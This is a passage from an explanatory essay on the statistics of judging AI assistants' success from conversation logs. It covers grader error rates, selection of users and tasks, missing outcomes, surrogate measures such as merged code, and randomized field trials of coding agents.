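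Suppose only 30% of the feedback conversations succeeded, and Claude's error rates are the same as before. Claude would label 55% of them successful, which is 25 points too high. On ordinary conversations, it labels 67% successful when the true rate is 54%, which is 13 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract 25 points from the 67% and estimate 42%, which is 12 points below the true rate.

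The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 54%, because changing the mix of successes and failures doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues point to this advantage, but it disappears if failures are easier to recognize in the feedback conversations, which seems likely when users have complained about them. If Claude caught 90% of those failures but only 60% of ordinary ones, the correction would raise the 67% to 71% instead of lowering it to 54%.

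Public conversations have the same weakness, since a grader's error rates on WildChat may not apply to Claude users. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. It could instead have a few authorized employees label a random sample and publish only the error rates. This would be statistically sounder, but it would break the rule that nobody reads private conversations for research.

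Even when reviewers have permission to read sessions, the length makes labeling them by hand slow. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in each, or roughly 9,600 words in all. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 38 minutes to read one session and more than 250 hours to read 400, before testing any code. Anthropic warns that even people's labels may not be a reliable standard for work this long and difficult.

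### The limits of human raters

The corrections also assume that the trusted labels are right. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree, or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. The two people who labeled task completion for Hicke and Tomlinson agreed on only 62% of a deliberately unrepresentative sample. Experts also find finished work hard to judge. In OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI and human work on professional tasks, experts agreed on which piece was better only about 70% of the time, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors.

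When panel members disagree about what a vague request meant, a fixed procedure such as a majority vote can produce a single label, but different panels may produce different labels. Part of the "error" that a correction removes is then the difference between how Claude and the panel read the request.

More raters would not help with facts missing from the transcript. If the analyst's financial model contains a sign error that appears only in the finished file, a human expert reading the conversation might call the session a success, as Claude did. The calibration set would then record Claude's label as correct, and Claude's estimated specificity would be too high. Correcting the 67% with those labels would give an estimate of how often human readers think Claude succeeded, which could be well above the share of users who got work they could use.

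## Which users and tasks appear in the logs

Even with perfect labels, a log study describes only the people and tasks in its sample. Selection happens at three levels. Only some people use the product, they use it for only some of their tasks, and the study samples only some of their conversations.

The analyst's session appears in a study of Claude only if the analyst uses Claude, asks it for the financial model instead of adapting last quarter's spreadsheet, and has the kind of account the study covers.

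Claude's users are far from representative of workers in general. Appel and colleagues found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person had 0.7% more Claude use per person. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of users, roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers. Only 12% of respondents were women. Some of that imbalance may reflect who chose to answer the survey.

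The tasks are also unusual, and not always easier. Appel and colleagues trained a model to predict the schooling each O*NET task requires. The average was 13.2 years for tasks across the US economy and 14.4 for those that appeared in Claude conversations. Within any kind of work, though, people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed. As METR points out, a high success rate in transcripts is therefore weak evidence about the tasks people never try with AI.

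### Plans and products outside the samples

The main studies each cover a limited set of products.

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 Economic Index | Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans, and API requests sent directly to Anthropic | Team and Enterprise plans, and Claude bought through other cloud companies |
| METR's study of its staff | Seven people's Claude Code sessions in one month | Other coding agents, chat assistants and work done without AI |
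| Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot | Conversations with a consumer chatbot in the United States | Microsoft's workplace assistants and users in other countries |

The absence of company plans from the data matters most for conclusions about work. A large bank probably pays for its analysts' accounts, so the Economic Index is more likely to include analysts who freelance or use personal accounts. Appel and colleagues describe their Claude.ai sample as mostly consumer use, and Claude classified only 46% of the conversations in it as work.

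Automated use appears mainly in the API sample, where Claude classified 74% of records as work and about three quarters as automation. It is sensible to leave this traffic out of a chat study, since often nobody is typing, but doing so can make work that moves to the API seem to disappear. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Much of the programming had moved to Claude Code, which someone looking only at the chat data could mistake for a loss of interest in programming with Claude.

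Smaller exclusions can affect particular results. In their geographic analysis, Appel and colleagues removed conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations. They also dropped Wyoming and the Seychelles because much of their traffic during the sample week was abusive.

### Conversations and people

Most log studies sample conversations, which gives heavy users more weight. Suppose one person has 50 conversations in a week and succeeds in 90% of them, while ten others have one conversation each, five of which succeed. The success rate per conversation is 50 out of 60, or 83%, but the average of the 11 people's success rates is about 54%.

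Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often the assistant succeeds, while the second measures how well it works for the average user. Saying "users succeed 83% of the time" would mislead most readers, who would think it describes the average user.

Appel and colleagues say Anthropic's earlier work found little difference between sampling conversations at random and balancing the sample by user. This suggests that the choice of sampling method has little effect on the overall mix of uses, but it could matter more for success rates, which may depend more on the user.

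Coding agents further complicate the choice of unit. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index labels each call as a distinct task. One afternoon of programming can therefore appear in the API sample many times, while a chat about the same program would count once.

Anthropic gave survey respondents more equal weight by sampling at most 20 sessions from each, which kept the heaviest users from dominating. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions because a handful is a noisy sample of how someone uses Claude. This removed the lightest users, who may include people who tried Claude a few times and found it useless.

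### A better model with a lower success rate

Suppose people have 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy and 60 are hard. A model would succeed on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so its success rate across all 100 tasks would be 54%. But users know roughly what the model can do, and they bring it 36 of the easy tasks and 6 of the hard ones. The expected number of successes is 32.4 + 1.8 = 34.2 out of 42, so the expected success rate in the log is about 81%.

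A better model then replaces it, succeeding on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Its true success rate is 68%. Users notice the improvement and start bringing 54 of the hard tasks along with the same 36 easy ones. The log now shows 61.2 successes out of 90, which is also 68%.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 100 tasks | Tasks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 30% | 54% | 81% |
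| New model | 95% | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The observed rate fell by 13 points even though the true rate rose by 14. If users had kept bringing the same 42 tasks, the observed rate would have risen to 89%.

In general, let nₖ be the number of tasks of type k that people have, bₖ the share of them that users bring to the assistant, and pₖ the success rate. Then

true rate = Σₖ nₖpₖ / Σₖ nₖ

observed rate = Σₖ nₖbₖpₖ / Σₖ nₖbₖ

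The two are equal if users bring the same share of every type. In the example, users brought 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones to the old model, but 90% of both to the new one, so the second log happens to give the right answer. A log alone does not reveal bₖ, because it omits the tasks that users did not bring to the model.

The numbers are invented, but the change in behavior is realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers gave coding agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

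### Task length in logs and on benchmarks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR assigns every model tasks from a fixed set, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results don't depend on which tasks users choose to give a model.

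Appel and colleagues calculated a similar measure from logs. They grouped conversations by O*NET task and compared each task's success rate with Claude's estimate of how long the task would take a person. In the API sample, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that they had to extend the line to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was in general use at the time, was 2 hours.

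Appel and colleagues offer two explanations. Chat users can correct Claude along the way, which isn't possible in a single API exchange or in METR's test. Users also choose which tasks to bring, based on what they think will work, how much effort it takes to explain the problem and how much time they hope to save. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the log will overstate what Claude can do.

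Both explanations are plausible, but the three figures are less comparable than they look. METR timed skilled contractors who were new to each project, whereas Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how long a professional who already had the background would take. METR's contractors would probably take longer on the same job, so using the same kind of worker for both measures would widen the gap. METR also checked most results automatically, while Claude judged its own success in the logs.

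The 19-hour estimate deserves the least weight because a small change in the line's slope moves it by hours. If the line passes near the sample averages of 67% success and 3.1 hours, it falls by only about one percentage point per extra hour. A slope of 0.8 points would move the 50% crossing to about 24 hours. Even on assigned tasks, difficulty does not rise evenly with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length for longer tasks.

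The API result does not need extrapolation, but it depends on how researchers weight the tasks. Claude's success rate in the API sample was 49%, on records averaging 1.7 hours of human work. The fitted line gives a success rate above 50% for tasks of that length. The most common API tasks therefore seem to succeed less often than rarer tasks of similar length, and a line that counted every record equally might cross 50% at a shorter task length.

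METR's 2 hours is uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if it were as large as the typical difference between two people. The 2 hours could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.6, a range that includes the API's 3.5. The rate of improvement was much more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

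METR's measurements have since far exceeded these figures. By May 2026, the models it tested were reaching the limits of its task set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update showed that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgment instead of a checkable answer.

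By then, some comparisons showed the opposite. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for research tasks that its staff delegated to agents. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are far below what METR's result would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths derived from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

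Naam concludes that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Benchmarks are also selective, since they favor tidy tasks with clear answers. But the OpenAI figures use a strict standard, counting only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison were also converted from a different index of model ability, not measured directly by METR.

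Logs can give longer horizons than a benchmark, as in January, or much shorter ones, as in November. The estimate rises when users avoid tasks the AI is likely to fail, and falls when researchers give it messy, ambitious work.

### Longer-standing users

The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index examined whether people get better at using Claude. Anthropic used three versions of the same regression to compare users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users.

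| Comparison | Higher success rate among longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Within the same O*NET task and request cluster | About 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The second comparison is between users who made similar requests, such as "Perform corporate financial analysis, valuation, and modeling for specific companies". This removed nearly half of the original gap, so longer-standing users apparently bring kinds of tasks that are more likely to succeed. Their requests tend to need more schooling to understand, so they are not simpler overall. The clusters with the most experienced users include AI research and startup fundraising, while newer users are more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores.

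Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. The remaining 3 or 4 points are consistent with this, but the sample includes only people who were still using Claude in February 2026. Someone who signed up a year earlier, got poor results and left had no conversations to sample. Many newer users will eventually leave for the same reason, but they are still in the data.

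This could produce the whole gap. Suppose 100 people sign up and each has the same number of conversations. Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of them and 55% of the time for the rest, so the overall success rate is 67.5%. Six months later, 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second remain, and none of them has become better at using Claude. Their overall success rate is 71.7%, about 4 points higher.

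Comparing people within the same task does not remove this problem, because those who leave may have done the same tasks as those who stay but with worse results. Early users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and expects to separate them better as it collects more data. Following the same people from the day they sign up would help show whether each person's success rate rises. Even then, models would be improving over the same months, and people might take on harder work as they learn.

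### Countries, states and school holidays

Across 117 countries, Appel and colleagues found lower success rates where users wrote more educated prompts, but they found the reverse across Washington, DC, and every US state except Wyoming.

"Education" here means the schooling needed to understand the prompt, not the user's own schooling. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks and fail more often. The positive relationship among states was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for factors such as income, type of use and task length, so it is weak evidence that education helps.

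Neither result shows what would happen if one user wrote more sophisticated prompts, because countries also differ in who uses Claude and why. In poorer countries with little adoption, early users are often technical or using Claude for coursework, while richer countries have more casual users. The averages are also noisy. Appel and colleagues included states with as few as 100 conversations, and with a sample that small, a success rate of 67% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

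The mix of tasks on the same product can change within a few months. Between the November 2025 and February 2026 samples, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to winter breaks in some countries. A rise in sign-ups from around February also brought in more casual users.

These shifts can change a success rate even if the model stays the same. If 7% of all conversations moved from software requests (61% judged successful) to personal life management (78%), the overall rate would rise by about 1.2 points.

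Each of these samples covered about a week, which balances weekdays and weekends but not term time and holidays. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day. Personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, so a study that compared a Saturday with a Tuesday could find a large change that was due only to the day of the week.

### Correcting for selection

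Comparing success within the same task removes the effect of people switching to different kinds of tasks. OpenAI similarly compares its agents' success within bands of estimated task length, and success generally rose in several bands between January and July 2026. But tasks in the same category can still differ in difficulty, since one financial model may need a single formula and another a full valuation. Appel and colleagues expect users to bring harder versions of familiar tasks to better models. People may also learn which tasks to delegate, which The Rundown AI notes could explain part of OpenAI's later improvement.

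OpenAI's comparison also excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. This avoids guessing, but it limits the results to work that leaves clear evidence of its outcome, and that work may go better or worse than the rest.

Researchers can reweight the logs to try to recover the true mix of tasks. In the invented example, easy tasks make up 40% of all tasks but 86% of those brought to the old model. Weighting each type by its true share gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%, the correct figure. Researchers could take the shares from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task, but the surveys don't cover personal use.

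Reweighting fails if users choose carefully among the hard tasks. Suppose the old model succeeds on 70% of the few hard tasks people bring it, because they picked promising ones, but would succeed on only 30% of all hard tasks. Reweighting would then give a success rate of 78% instead of the correct 54%. It also makes the estimate depend heavily on rare conversations. Each hard task in the old log would count nine times as much as an easy one, and by a standard approximation the 42 tasks would be only as informative as about 16 from a properly balanced sample. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of tasks that nobody brings.

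Researchers can also compare conversations from shortly before and after a new model comes out, as METR did in its Anthropic pilot. The user base and its habits should change less over a few days than over several months. In the example, a comparison made before users adjusted would show success rising from 81% to 89%. This understates the true gain of 14 points because the log still contains few of the hard tasks on which the model improved most.

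A comparison of conversations before and after a model's release should include all users, whichever model they used, because people choose models to suit their work. In February 2026, paying users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones, so comparing users of a new model with users of an old one would partly compare programmers with students. A release can also attract new customers and prompt existing ones to try problems the last model couldn't solve. Restricting the sample to people who already had accounts would exclude the new customers, but existing customers could still bring harder problems on the first day.

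## What happens after the conversation ends

Selection determines which conversations researchers see. For most of those conversations, nobody recorded how the work turned out.

The damage this does depends on why the results are missing. Let Y be 1 if the work turned out well and 0 if it did not, let R be 1 if anyone recorded which, and let X stand for everything the log shows, such as the task and the length of the session. Results are missing at random if

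P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The condition is that, among conversations that look alike in the log, good and bad results are equally likely to be recorded. A company that phoned a random tenth of its users and reached all of them would meet it. But if analysts tend to come back only when a model fails and they need help, whether a result is recorded depends on the result itself, and most recorded results will be failures.

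Nobody can tell the two situations apart using only the recorded results, because the test would need the missing ones. Experiments can have the same problem. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers in one of its trials held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs ratings are the most common outcome that users record themselves, but they are rare. In the Google data behind *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Only about 2% of their conversations contained any rating.

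Most ratings are positive. Sharma and colleagues report that 76% of the ratings in their Claude.ai data were thumbs up in October 2024, and 73% in November. They warn that people who rate are a self-selected group. Tomlinson and colleagues kept their rated Copilot conversations in a separate sample for the same reason.

Very different levels of satisfaction can produce 75% positive ratings. Users may have liked half of all answers and been three times as likely to rate an answer they liked as one they disliked, or they may have liked 90% of answers and been three times as likely to rate one they disliked.

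People seem to rate selectively. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a survey in which about 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Most tended to rate songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about, and somewhat more often than songs they hated.

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to estimate how satisfied customers were when they left no rating. They studied about 167,000 chats between Samsung customers and human support agents. Customers had rated 16.2% of the chats, and 79.7% of those ratings were neutral or positive. A neural network trained to predict ratings from the chats predicted neutral or positive ratings for 45.5% of the unrated ones. Combining the two groups gives about 51% for all customers, far below the 80% from ratings alone.

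That large correction is right only if, after similar chats, customers who left no rating were as satisfied as those who left one, because the network learned only from rated chats. It would give the same estimate for a contented customer and for one who closed the window in disgust without typing a complaint. And people who contact a support desk already have a problem with their phone, so the 34-point gap may differ in size, or even direction, for AI assistants.

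### Bounds that need no assumption

Researchers can also work out what the recorded results establish without guessing why the rest are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Let r be the share of conversations with a known result, p the success rate among them, and q the unknown success rate among the others. The true rate is

θ = rp + (1 − r)q

and q can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose researchers know the outcome of 300 conversations out of 1,000, and 240 of the 300 succeeded. If all 700 others failed, the true rate is 240/1,000, or 24%. If all 700 succeeded, it is 940/1,000, or 94%.

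The interval is 70 points wide because 70% of the results are missing. It would be just as wide with a million conversations if the same share were missing. For Samsung, the bounds are 13% and 97%. If 2% of conversations were rated, as at Google, and 75% of those ratings were positive, the true figure would be between 1.5% and 99.5%. Comparisons are even more uncertain. If two assistants each had bounds of 24% and 94%, the difference between them could be up to 70 points in either direction.

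To get a narrower answer, researchers have to assume something about the 700.

| Added assumption | True success rate | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24–94% | |
| Unrecorded results are as good as recorded ones | 80% | People report mostly successes, or mostly failures |
| Unrecorded results are no better than recorded ones | 24–80% | Satisfied users leave without a word |
| The two success rates differ by at most 20 points | 66–94% | The gap is larger, as in Samsung's estimated 34 points |
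| No record means failure | 24% | Some people used the work and told nobody |

A common compromise is to assume that results are missing at random within each kind of task. Suppose half of the 1,000 conversations were about coding and half were about writing. Researchers know the results of 250 coding conversations, 225 of them successes, and 50 writing conversations, 15 of them successes. The success rates are 90% and 30%, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 60%. The simple average of the known results is 80% because coding results are easier to find and so are overrepresented. The adjustment is sensible, but its estimate would be too low if people reported back on writing mainly when an editor had rejected it.

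These bounds also require knowing how many results are missing, and sometimes nobody does.

### From the session to the commit

Software is the easiest work to follow, because each later step leaves a dated record. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commit.

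To find out how much of the agents' code people kept, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in order, tagged each line the agent had written, and looked for those lines in the commit. They found about 59% of them. Users had deleted most of the rest, and agents had overwritten about 8%. A deleted line might have survived in another form, so the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases, nothing resembling the code appeared in the commit.

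The figure rose from 44% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59% in September. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The calculation covers only the sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to a commit, about 48% of the total.

If a developer gives up on the agent's work and commits nothing, the session never enters the dataset. These sessions are missing because they went badly, and nobody can count them. Baumann and colleagues show how much they could lower the average success score, which a model put at 73 out of 100 for the recorded sessions. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and scored zero, the average would be 66, and if they made up 30%, it would be 51. Giving both figures is more informative than giving a single corrected one, since readers can choose the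 share they find believable.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Passing tests is one kind of hard evidence that counts toward verified success. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared test results with the judgment of the software's maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader marks each solution by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

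Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

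METR was also missing some outcomes, because maintainers did not review most of the patches that failed the tests. It assumed maintainers would have rejected all of these, then had them review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found valid fixes for only one of the 27 problems. That supports the assumption, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of valid fixes as high as about 19%. Correcting for the observed rate barely changed the results.

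The review shows that a passing test and an acceptable patch are different outcomes, and a log often contains only the test result. This evidence doesn't justify halving the success rates of coding sessions, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and each had a single attempt, whereas a user who dislikes the style of a patch can ask for another.

### Merged, released and used

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44.

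The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because defects can take longer than two weeks to appear and neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain.

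It is unclear how much of the doubling was due to AI. He et al. compared developers before and after they started using AI with their colleagues over the same months, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to adoption and continued use. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, and AI could have caused all, some or none of it.

After code is merged, it still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

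| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between these stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

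Counting releases is also flawed, because a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two. Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone used the released software. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for themselves, which would probably include an analyst's spreadsheet tool.

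### Medical advice and the people who asked for it

Advice leaves fewer traces than code, so researchers may have to set up situations in which people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this for medical questions in a trial that the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes as the largest of its kind. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK had to identify a likely condition and decide what to do about it, such as going to the hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three AI models or any other source they liked.

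The models identified the conditions well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did not. These people did no better than those who used more traditional methods, according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see where information was lost. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect details, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). The first problem is especially hard to detect in a log study. If someone leaves out a key symptom, the model may give a reasonable answer to the case as described, and a grader reading the transcript would have no reason to mark it down. The researchers could see the omission because they had set the cases and knew what each participant should have typed.

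The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so the trial does not show how people would do with an assistant from late 2026. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, since these models already did well without a person in between. A newer model might solve it by asking about missing symptoms. People acting out a set case may also describe it differently from people who are ill.

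### When an early signal can stand in for a later one

Learning whether code worked can take months, so researchers often use an earlier signal, such as a commit. Medical statisticians call such a signal a surrogate outcome. For example, a drug trial might measure blood pressure after weeks instead of heart attacks after years.

A surrogate has to predict the later outcome, but prediction alone is not enough. Let T be 1 if someone used AI and 0 if not, S the early signal and Y the later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition, which amounts to

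P(Y = 1 | S, T) = P(Y = 1 | S)

For code, this means that once we know a change was merged, learning that AI wrote it should not affect our estimate of whether it will still work next year.

Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month without AI, and 90 of them work. With AI it merges 200. If the condition holds, 90% of those still work, which is 180. If only 80% of the 200 work, the company has 160 working changes. If only 45% work, it has 90, the same as before, even though it merges twice as many.

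A surrogate measure can become less reliable over time, as the merge rate did at the company He and colleagues studied. A merge used to imply that a colleague had looked at the code. But the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate stayed nearly flat, but He and colleagues point out that it is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automated. The chief technology officer had also made merged pull requests the target, which gave people a reason to produce more of them regardless of their value. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found none.

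SWE-chat gives a clearer example of how the share of code users keep can mislead as a measure of success. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. But an automated security scanner also found more new vulnerabilities in the agent-written commits, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may keep more code in agent-written sessions because they scrutinize it less. The projects may also differ, and a scanner's warning does not mean that anyone could exploit the flaw, but a kept line plainly did not mean the same thing in both kinds of session.

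Some signals are too weak to be useful. At Google, developers whose prompts sounded happier in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant again in the next, but the correlation was 0.15, so prompt sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

Checking a surrogate requires later outcomes for at least some of the work done with AI and some done without it. A company could collect those outcomes for one model and rely on commits for the next, as long as it repeated the check when its review process changed or the models started writing a different kind of code.

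### Asking users and linking records

A follow-up survey can ask users whether they got what they wanted, which Anthropic could not do in its Claude Code study. In the example with 700 missing results, suppose researchers contact a random 100 of those users a month later. If 90 reply and 54 of them report success, the success rate for the 100 lies between 54% and 64%, depending on the outcomes of the ten who did not reply. The rate for all 1,000 conversations is then between 62% and 69%. This narrows the range from 70 points to 7, not counting a sampling error of about 7 points.

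That depends on people answering. If only 30 reply and 18 report success, the interval runs from 37% to 86%. Following up persistently with a small random sample usually works better than emailing everyone once. Users asked the next day may not know how the work turned out, and users asked after a year may not remember the session. Even a complete survey records only what users believe, so an analyst who never noticed the sign error would report a success.

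Business records don't rely on people's memory. He and colleagues matched developers' GitHub accounts to their AI tool logs through company logins, then added job roles from personnel files, which they could link by name and email for about 91% of current employees. The company anonymized the data, but only after someone had connected each person's AI use to their output and job. The data remain proprietary, so other researchers can't check the results.

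Linking a conversation to outside records reduces privacy because the combined record reveals more than its parts. To connect the analyst's session to the firm's books, someone would need an identifier kept in both, and whoever held the result could see the client's finances and how much of the analyst's work an assistant had done. A system that gives researchers only aggregated results is meant to prevent this exposure. The AI company could match the records internally and publish only totals, but it would first have to obtain the firm's data, and the firm may have promised its clients not to share it.

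Consent makes it more acceptable to link conversations to what happened afterwards, but it also reintroduces selection bias. The developers in SWE-chat agreed to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues removed names, contact details and passwords before releasing them. The dataset is open to anyone, but it covers early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. Few people would agree to publish a conversation about their symptoms along with the hospital records that followed.

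## Randomized field trials and how their results compare with log estimates

A follow-up survey can show whether an analyst's financial model proved sound, but not how long the analyst would have needed to build it without the assistant. Log studies use a language model to estimate that time, while randomized field trials measure how long a comparison group takes without the assistant.

### What chance assignment buys

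Let T be 1 for people who have the AI and 0 for people who don't, and let Y be a result, such as the pull requests someone merges in a month. As before, Y1 and Y0 are the values Y would take with and without AI, and E means an average. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y1 − Y0 | T=1] + (E[Y0 | T=1] − E[Y0 | T=0])

The first part is the effect of the AI on the people who had it. The part in brackets is how much the groups would have differed without the AI, and it can be large when people choose for themselves whether to use it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, than those who had been creating none. Adopters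 would therefore have merged more code than other engineers even if the agent had no effect. The study's estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests because of the agent depends on how well it estimated what they would have merged without it.

When researchers randomly assign access to the AI, the bracketed term is zero on average, so the simple difference between the groups estimates the effect.

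Chance usually decides only who is offered the AI, not who uses it. Suppose 70% of the people offered an assistant use it, 20% of the others get one elsewhere, and the offer saves an average of one hour per person per week. That hour comes from the 50% whose use the offer changed, so the effect on them is 1/0.5, or two hours. In general,

effect on people whose use changed = difference in results / difference in use

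This holds if the offer affects results only through use and doesn't discourage anyone from using AI. Comparing the people who use the assistant with the control group would bring back selection bias, because people choose whether to use it.

### Trials with the agents of 2026

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave two months of Claude Code to 400 of them chosen at random, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The researchers with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

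Free access raised AI use only modestly, because many people in the control group used AI too. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data, 42% to analyze it and 39% to check the robustness of their results, compared with 25%, 35% and 28% in the control group. The trial therefore tested the effect of somewhat more AI use. Six months is also a short time in which to finish a social science paper, so the lack of additional papers is weak evidence that agents don't help people finish. The extra projects are only an early signal, since some may never become papers.

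The study also included about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice. They produced more research than nonadopters, and an automated grader scored their work higher on quality. The trial weakens the case for crediting the agents with these differences, although early adopters may gain more from agents than people who need a free subscription to try one.

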